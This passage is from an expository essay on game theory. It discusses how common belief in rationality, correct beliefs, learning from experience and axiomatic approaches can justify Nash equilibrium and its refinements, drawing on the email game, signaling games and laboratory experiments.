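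The result depends on treating someone who stops reasoning at the tenth step as clearly different from someone who continues, even if their first ten orders of belief are identical. A theorist who couldn't distinguish them would have less reason to trust the result. The result also applies only to strict equilibria. In the entry game, "enter, share" is strict, but "stay out, fight" is not, because the incumbent loses nothing by planning to share if the entrant stays out. Few people in experiments take more than a few steps of reasoning, so players can reasonably doubt each other's depth of reasoning.

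### Whether the email game counts against common belief in rationality

In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) takes it to be obvious that attacking in the email game can be rational after a few messages, in the modest sense that it makes sense to do so. If theory implies otherwise, Lederman argues, at least one of its assumptions about common knowledge must be false. Lederman examines the assumption of common belief in rationality most closely. Theorists have often taken the game to show instead that people need common knowledge to coordinate.

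Lederman starts with an older story about two generals who will win if they both attack but suffer a disaster if only one does. They can communicate only by sending messengers through the enemy camp. If they are rational and commonly believe that they are, they attack only if they commonly believe that they will. No number of messages can create that common belief. Yet it would be strange for them to stay in camp after seventeen messages had arrived.

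One could reply that attacking is irrational, however natural it seems. Lederman answers that people regularly coordinate in everyday situations with the same structure, and that a theory meant to explain ordinary behaviour should not count all of this as a mistake. Another reply is that the generals acquire common belief after several messages. But a general could see exactly where the chain of knowledge breaks off and still reasonably conclude that the other, having received three messages, will attack. One could also add common belief in rationality to the story. Lederman replies that our intuition is about what it would make sense for people to do, not about people with such a belief.

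Lederman then shows how rational players can attack without common knowledge of rationality. In this version of the email game, players who attack together each get 1, a player who attacks alone loses 2, and each message has a 10% chance of being lost. Suppose player 2 has received one message and had no answer to her reply. She is 60% sure that player 1 is someone who attacks once he has sent a message, which is irrational given his beliefs. Otherwise, he attacks only if he received her reply, and the chance of that is 9/19. She therefore thinks there is about a 79% chance that he will attack, which gives attacking an expected payoff of 7/19, so she attacks. A player who is certain of facing her can then rationally attack after two messages. By adding more types of player, Lederman can make the players certain of each other's rationality for any finite number of steps and still have them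 attack.

These models show that rational people can attack, but do not predict that they will. A player who suspects the other of irrational caution has just as good a reason to hold back. Lederman also leaves open which assumption about common knowledge is at fault. The endless exchange of messages may be partly to blame, since Binmore and Larry Samuelson point out that players can also coordinate if the number of messages is limited. The sender of the last possible message is then 90% sure that it arrived, whereas in the endless exchange each player thinks their latest message was more likely lost than not.

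Lederman compares common knowledge of rationality to the point masses of classical physics, which make calculations easier and often give the right answer although real objects have size. The theory of individual choice does not require a rational person to be certain that others are rational, which is a fair objection to treating common knowledge of rationality as part of what rationality means. But the objection does not affect theorists who use the assumption as a benchmark, as long as they notice when its predictions are wrong.

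### What people do when information is almost public

Lederman cites experiments in which people who play games very similar to the email game for the first time often attack after only a few messages. Experiments with global games also suggest that people are much less sensitive than the theory predicts to the difference between common knowledge and something close to it.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups who all saw the same information about payoffs with groups whose members each saw a private signal. In theory, shared information allows several equilibria and private information only one. But the groups behaved much alike, and people in both generally switched from one action to the other at some threshold. The thresholds were closer to the global-game solution in the groups with private signals, and deviated towards the equilibrium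 with the highest payoffs in the groups with shared information. The point at which a group coordinated was no harder to predict with shared information. When payoffs changed, behaviour changed in the direction that the global-game solution implies.

Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, found that models in which people reason only a few steps can explain both the thresholds and the differences between public and private information, whereas equilibrium gets their roles wrong. Someone who reasons only two or three steps never reaches the remote doubts that the email game depends on.

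The global-game solution may therefore predict well for reasons unrelated to long chains of reasoning. In games where all players have the same payoffs, it coincides with the simple rule of choosing the best reply to the belief that every possible share of other players choosing an action is equally likely. Heinemann (2024) separated the two in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* by giving players different payoffs, and the simple rule predicted individual choices better.

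## Correct beliefs, from reasoning or from experience

Every refinement starts from the Nash equilibria of a game and discards some of them, so justifying a refinement first requires explaining why players would be in a Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to what the others actually do, but rationality only ensures that it is a best reply to what she believes they will do. If her beliefs are correct, her choice is a best reply to their actual play too, but common belief in rationality does not make her beliefs correct.

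In the game of the café and the park, Ann and Bob can miss each other even though both are rational and neither doubts the other's rationality, because each is wrong about where the other will go. Learning more about each other's rationality would not help them, but it would help Ann to learn what Bob expects. If she knew that he expected her at the park, she could work out that he would go there, and join him.

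### What Nash equilibrium requires

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the weakest conditions that guarantee an equilibrium. In their terms, a player knows something if she gives it probability 1. Their simplest result is that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows that any other is rational.

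One of their examples amounts to a version of the café and park game in which Ann and Bob each get 2 if they meet at the café, 1 if they meet at the park, and 0 if they miss each other. Both go to the park, and each is certain that the other will. But Ann thinks there is a one-half chance that Bob considers her equally likely to go to either place. In that case he would expect 1 from the café and 0.5 from the park, so going to the park would be irrational. Ann therefore thinks there is a one-half chance that Bob is irrational, even though they are in equilibrium.

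Their main results concern players who are unsure what the others will do. A player's conjecture is the probabilities she gives to the others' choices. Suppose two players know both players' payoffs and conjectures, and know that both are rational. Then the two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, take any choice that Bob thinks Ann might make. He knows her payoffs and her conjecture, and he knows that she is rational, so this choice must be a best reply to her conjecture. Likewise, any choice she thinks he might make must be a best reply to his conjecture.

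This is an equilibrium of beliefs, and the players' actual choices may not match. If Ann and Bob each give the other a one-third chance of going to the café, each expects a payoff of two-thirds from either place. Even if they know all this about each other, Ann may go to the café while Bob goes to the park.

With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, though it is still enough that each player knows the payoffs and knows that everyone is rational. One reason for the stronger conditions is that Ann and Bob may disagree about what Carol will do, while a Nash equilibrium allows only one forecast of her choice. Aumann and Brandenburger show that the two-player conditions would not be enough even if everyone agreed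 about everyone else, because a player may think that two opponents' choices are linked, whereas Nash equilibrium treats them as independent.

Common knowledge of rationality is not one of these conditions, although theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had often written as if Nash equilibrium depended on common knowledge. If the payoffs and conjectures are common knowledge and each player knows that everyone is rational, then common knowledge of rationality follows, but the proof does not use it.

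The conditions also support every Nash equilibrium, even the unreasonable ones. In the entry game, the two firms can meet all the conditions while playing the equilibrium with the empty threat, so a refinement needs further conditions.

It is hard to see how players could know each other's conjectures just by thinking. Dekel and Siniscalchi consider the conditions for equilibrium too strong to justify it. In their view, the results spell out the textbook reading of equilibrium as rationality plus correct beliefs, which suggests that equilibrium behaviour "cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone". Ann and Bob's game with three rows and columns is an exception. Only one strategy for each player survives the removals, so players with common belief in rationality must predict each other correctly. But a game with only one rationalizable outcome doesn't need a refinement, and the conclusion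 still applies to the games for which theorists invented refinements.

### Refinements that include common knowledge of rationality

Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They describe common knowledge of rationality as "deeply embedded in many game-theoretic solution concepts" and use it to characterize several refinements. Their models contain a set of ways the game could go, and each player starts with probabilities over them. Rationality is common knowledge if the players are rational in all these cases.

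The models for refinements use infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. An equilibrium passes a test if some model of the right kind exists.

| Solution concept | Players' initial probabilities | What rationality requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalizability | May differ between players | A best reply to the player's beliefs |
| Correlated equilibrium | The same for all players | A best reply to the player's beliefs |
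| Nash equilibrium | The same for all, with independent choices | A best reply to the player's beliefs |
| Sequential equilibrium | As for Nash, but every move has at least an infinitesimal probability | At every point reached, at most an infinitesimal loss |
| Quasi-perfect equilibrium | As for sequential equilibrium | At every point reached, an exactly optimal plan for the rest of the game |
| Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium | As for sequential equilibrium | At every point reached, an exactly optimal move |

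(In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player their part, and each player wants to follow the recommendation.)

In the entry game, suppose the entrant has only an infinitesimal chance of entering, and the incumbent plans to fight if it does. The model then includes a case where the entrant enters and the incumbent fights, getting −1 instead of the 1 it would get by not fighting. The incumbent is irrational in that case, however improbable, so rationality is not common knowledge and the equilibrium fails.

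The last rows of the table differ when a mistake barely lowers a player's expected payoff. This happens with the three voters who all prefer the first candidate but all vote for the second. If the others make infinitesimally rare slips, a voter loses only an infinitesimal amount by voting for the second candidate. Sequential equilibrium allows that vote, but trembling-hand perfection does not.

Common knowledge of rationality appears in every row, so it cannot explain why one concept is stricter than another. The differences come from the probabilities and from how exact the players must be. From the third row down, the model's probabilities come from the equilibrium being tested, so the players agree from the start about how the game will go. Halpern and Moses point out that their result is therefore compatible with Aumann and Brandenburger's. Each Nash equilibrium has a model with common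 knowledge of rationality, but players can be in that equilibrium without having common knowledge of rationality.

The modeler also chooses the probabilities of slips, which determine what players believe after an unexpected move. In the beer–quiche game, the quiche equilibrium is sequential because the modeler may assume that wimps accidentally drink beer much more often than surly senders do.

### Checking the conditions in the laboratory

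Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions also suggest where to look when people do not play a Nash equilibrium. Healy's (2013) slides, *Epistemic Conditions for the Failure of Nash Equilibrium*, list people's preferences, beliefs and rationality as possible causes. An experimenter who observes only choices cannot tell these apart, so Healy asked people how they valued the outcomes of a game, what they expected the opponent to do, and what they thought the opponent expected of them.

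The three causes mattered to different degrees in different games. In the centipede game, the explanation was that some players were altruists and their selfish opponents correctly expected this. In the Prisoners' Dilemma on the 2013 slides, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. Cooperating is rational for a player who likes fairness enough to prefer the even $2 to the uneven $3, if she expects her opponent to cooperate. But Healy found that many people cooperated although they knew it would lead to an outcome they liked less. In other games where each player had two choices, people showed no concern for the opponent's payoff, but some still played irrationally, apparently because of loss aversion or stubbornness.

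These results count against Nash equilibrium even among people whose beliefs are correct, because players sometimes violate the simplest of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions, that each player is rational. The measure of rationality may be too strict, though. It considers only how people rank outcomes, so it counts someone as irrational if she cooperates because she thinks defecting is wrong whatever the result.

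### What experience cannot correct

If reasoning does not supply correct beliefs, experience might. People who play the same game many times against different opponents can learn what opponents usually do without knowing anything about their payoffs or rationality, but they learn only about moves that someone makes.

In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine used the term self-confirming equilibrium for a state in which learning from experience may stop. Each player chooses a best reply to her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts them, but her beliefs about situations that never arise may be wrong.

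Such an outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob run a business that pays each of them 1. Either can call in an arbitrator, who will award 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each is sure the arbitrator would favour the other, so neither calls, and they never discover that one of them is wrong. In a Nash equilibrium they would have to agree on the probability that the arbitrator would favour Ann. Ann would refrain from calling only if that probability was at most one third, and Bob only if it was at least two thirds, so at least one of them would call.

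Refinements mostly concern beliefs about situations that don't arise in play. If entrants always stay out because they expect a price war, they never see an incumbent share the market. Subgame perfection rules out their behaviour, but years of experience might not change it. An entrant who knows the incumbent's payoffs can correct the mistake with one step of reasoning. In a signaling game, knowing the payoffs isn't enough, because the best response to an unexpected message depends on who sent it.

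An entrant can also learn how incumbents respond by entering. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that all incumbents fight and a 10% chance that they all share. Entering once has an expected payoff of −0.8, but if the incumbents share, she can earn 1 in every later round. If she values each round at δ times the one before, the expected value of those later payoffs is 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ), so she should enter if δ is above eight-ninths. A less patient entrant stays out and never learns whether the incumbents would share.

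### Patient learners in signaling games

Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, turn this idea into a theory of off-path beliefs. In their model, large populations of senders and receivers meet at random each period to play the same signaling game. Some players die after each period and are replaced by newcomers. A sender sees only the response to the message she sent, so she must try a message to learn how receivers respond to it. Receivers learn the sender's type at the end of each meeting. When players live very long and are very patient, which is the case Fudenberg and He study, senders try every message that seems promising but spend most of their lives sending the ones that have worked best.

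An unexpected message is therefore rare rather than impossible, and different types try it at different rates. Suppose everyone in the beer–quiche game eats quiche and avoids a duel. A wimp gets 3 and cannot do better, so once he has learned this he has no reason to try beer. A surly sender gets 2 and might get 3, so he has a reason to try it early in life. Receivers learn that beer drinkers are mostly surly and stop fighting them, and the surly senders switch to beer. The receivers reach the same conclusion as they would by applying the intuitive criterion, but they reach it by observing how often beer drinkers are surly.

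Fudenberg and He prove two theorems, both of which assume that some of the players' preferences between their options are strict. The first is that every outcome patient learners can reach satisfies a test stricter than the intuitive criterion but weaker than divine equilibrium. The second is that patient learners can reach the outcome of every equilibrium that passes another test, which is stricter than divine equilibrium.

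The theorems leave open whether learning could lead to certain equilibria. In one example, workers of high or low ability choose between no higher education, college and a PhD. Both types enjoy college and dislike doing a PhD. Patient learners can reach the equilibrium in which everyone goes to college and employers always pay a medium wage. In another equilibrium, everyone gets a PhD because employers pay a low wage to anyone without one. The theorems leave the PhD equilibrium open because it passes the first test but not the second.

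Reasoning still has a small part in the model. Players know each other's payoffs and that the others are rational, but Fudenberg and He assume no further steps, and say they are sceptical of iterated rationality. This one step can make a difference, as in a variant of the beer–quiche game where the receiver has a third response that is never in his interest but that weak senders particularly like. Weak senders who do not know his payoffs may try the unusual message more often than strong ones, hoping for that response, and receivers then have no reason to associate the message with strength. Senders who know his payoffs never hope for it, so strong senders try the message more often than weak ones.

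Receivers can also learn less when senders know the receiver's payoffs. In another example, two types of sender get 2 from the usual message. The unusual message would give the first type 5 if the receiver responded in a way that is bad for the receiver, and at most −3 otherwise. It never gives the second type more than 1. If senders know the receiver's payoffs, neither type ever tries the unusual message, so receivers can keep whatever beliefs about it they started with. If senders don't know those payoffs, the first type tries it, and receivers learn that the first type sends it.

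Learning from experience is a better foundation for beliefs after a surprise than common belief in rationality, because it explains why the beliefs would be accurate. But it applies only where many people play the same game for a long time and receivers eventually find out whom they faced. Employers may learn about degrees this way, but a firm that faces only one hostile takeover cannot learn about takeovers from its own experience. Learning may also take longer than a laboratory session. In Brandts and Holt's experiments, when early experience favoured the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion rejects, people settled on it.

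### Choosing axioms instead of beliefs

A third way to defend refinements is to set conditions on the solution concept rather than on the players, as Kohlberg and Mertens proposed in 1986. They thought refinements should follow from principles of individual decision-making, and listed properties that a good concept should have, but did not feel ready to state axioms. Their stable sets are, roughly, minimal sets of equilibria such that, whatever small mistakes players are forced to make, the resulting game has an equilibrium close to the set. These sets lacked some of the listed properties, and Mertens later strengthened the definition to supply them.

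Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, give axioms for games with any number of players. They place three requirements on a solution, which is a connected set of Nash equilibria.

1. It contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium. This is the backward-induction axiom.
2. It does not change when someone adds dominated strategies that make no strategic difference.
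3. It does not change when someone adds players whose choices make no strategic difference to the original ones.

They prove that Mertens's stable sets satisfy all three axioms. Except in games with coincidental payoffs, any other concept that satisfies the axioms must select solutions that contain a stable set.

Such harmless-looking conditions can have strong implications, as the outside-option game shows. Player 1 can stay out and get 2 for certain, or enter a game in which player 2 chooses L or R. Now suppose that if player 1 doesn't stay out directly, he can also choose a lottery. With probability three-quarters it gives both players their payoffs from staying out, and with probability one-quarter it makes him enter and play T. The lottery adds nothing new, because he could already have randomized in this way.

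| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Lottery** | 2.25, 1.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The lottery strictly dominates B. Player 2 does better with L against both T and the lottery, so she plays L. Player 1 then gets 3 by playing T, so he does not stay out. In this version, backward induction alone gives the forward-induction outcome. If adding a redundant option must not change the solution, player 1 should not stay out in the original game either. Govindan and Wilson reject the quiche equilibrium in a similar way, by giving the wimp an extra option that is slightly worse for him than tossing a coin between the two breakfasts.

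Adding a dominated strategy can change a game's solution, as Kohlberg and Mertens had noticed. Suppose player 1 has only one strategy and player 2 gets 2 whether she goes left or right. Then add a strategy for player 1 that is always worse for him. Although he won't use it, a cautious player 2 will choose whichever direction would give her more if he did. Govindan and Wilson avoid this problem by applying their axiom only when the other players can translate any belief about the larger game into an equivalent belief about the original one, without changing how they rank their own choices.

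The axioms do not mention players' beliefs about each other's rationality, but the backward-induction axiom, itself a refinement, restricts those beliefs. Much like belief in future rationality, it requires player 2 to expect sensible play from player 1 even after player 1 has unexpectedly chosen not to stay out.

Accepting the invariance axioms also means taking a side in the dispute about surprises. If entry is a slip, player 1's options matter because they determine what he can slip into. In the original game, entering and playing B is a mistake that loses player 1 less than entering and playing T, so player 2 has a reason to expect B. The lottery removes that reason. A theorist who sees surprises as slips can therefore refuse to treat the two games as equivalent. The axioms show that nobody can consistently accept backward induction and this kind of invariance while keeping the equilibrium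 in which player 1 stays out, but they do not show that a player who keeps it is reasoning badly.

Govindan and Wilson defend invariance as the absence of framing effects, which occur when people respond differently to different descriptions of the same problem. This is a reasonable requirement for ideal players, but it describes real players poorly, because their use of forward induction seems to depend on whether they see a game as a sequence of moves or as a table.

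Stable sets are also hard to use. Govindan and Wilson call checking for stability "a forbidding task" and suggest approximating stability in practice with invariance, forward induction and the removal of dominated strategies. Their axioms apply to concepts that select among Nash equilibria, so Govindan and Wilson assume that players have correct beliefs about what the others will do. Players might come to have correct beliefs through learning, but Fudenberg and He's theorems cover only signaling games and do not establish that patient learners would end up at a stable outcome.
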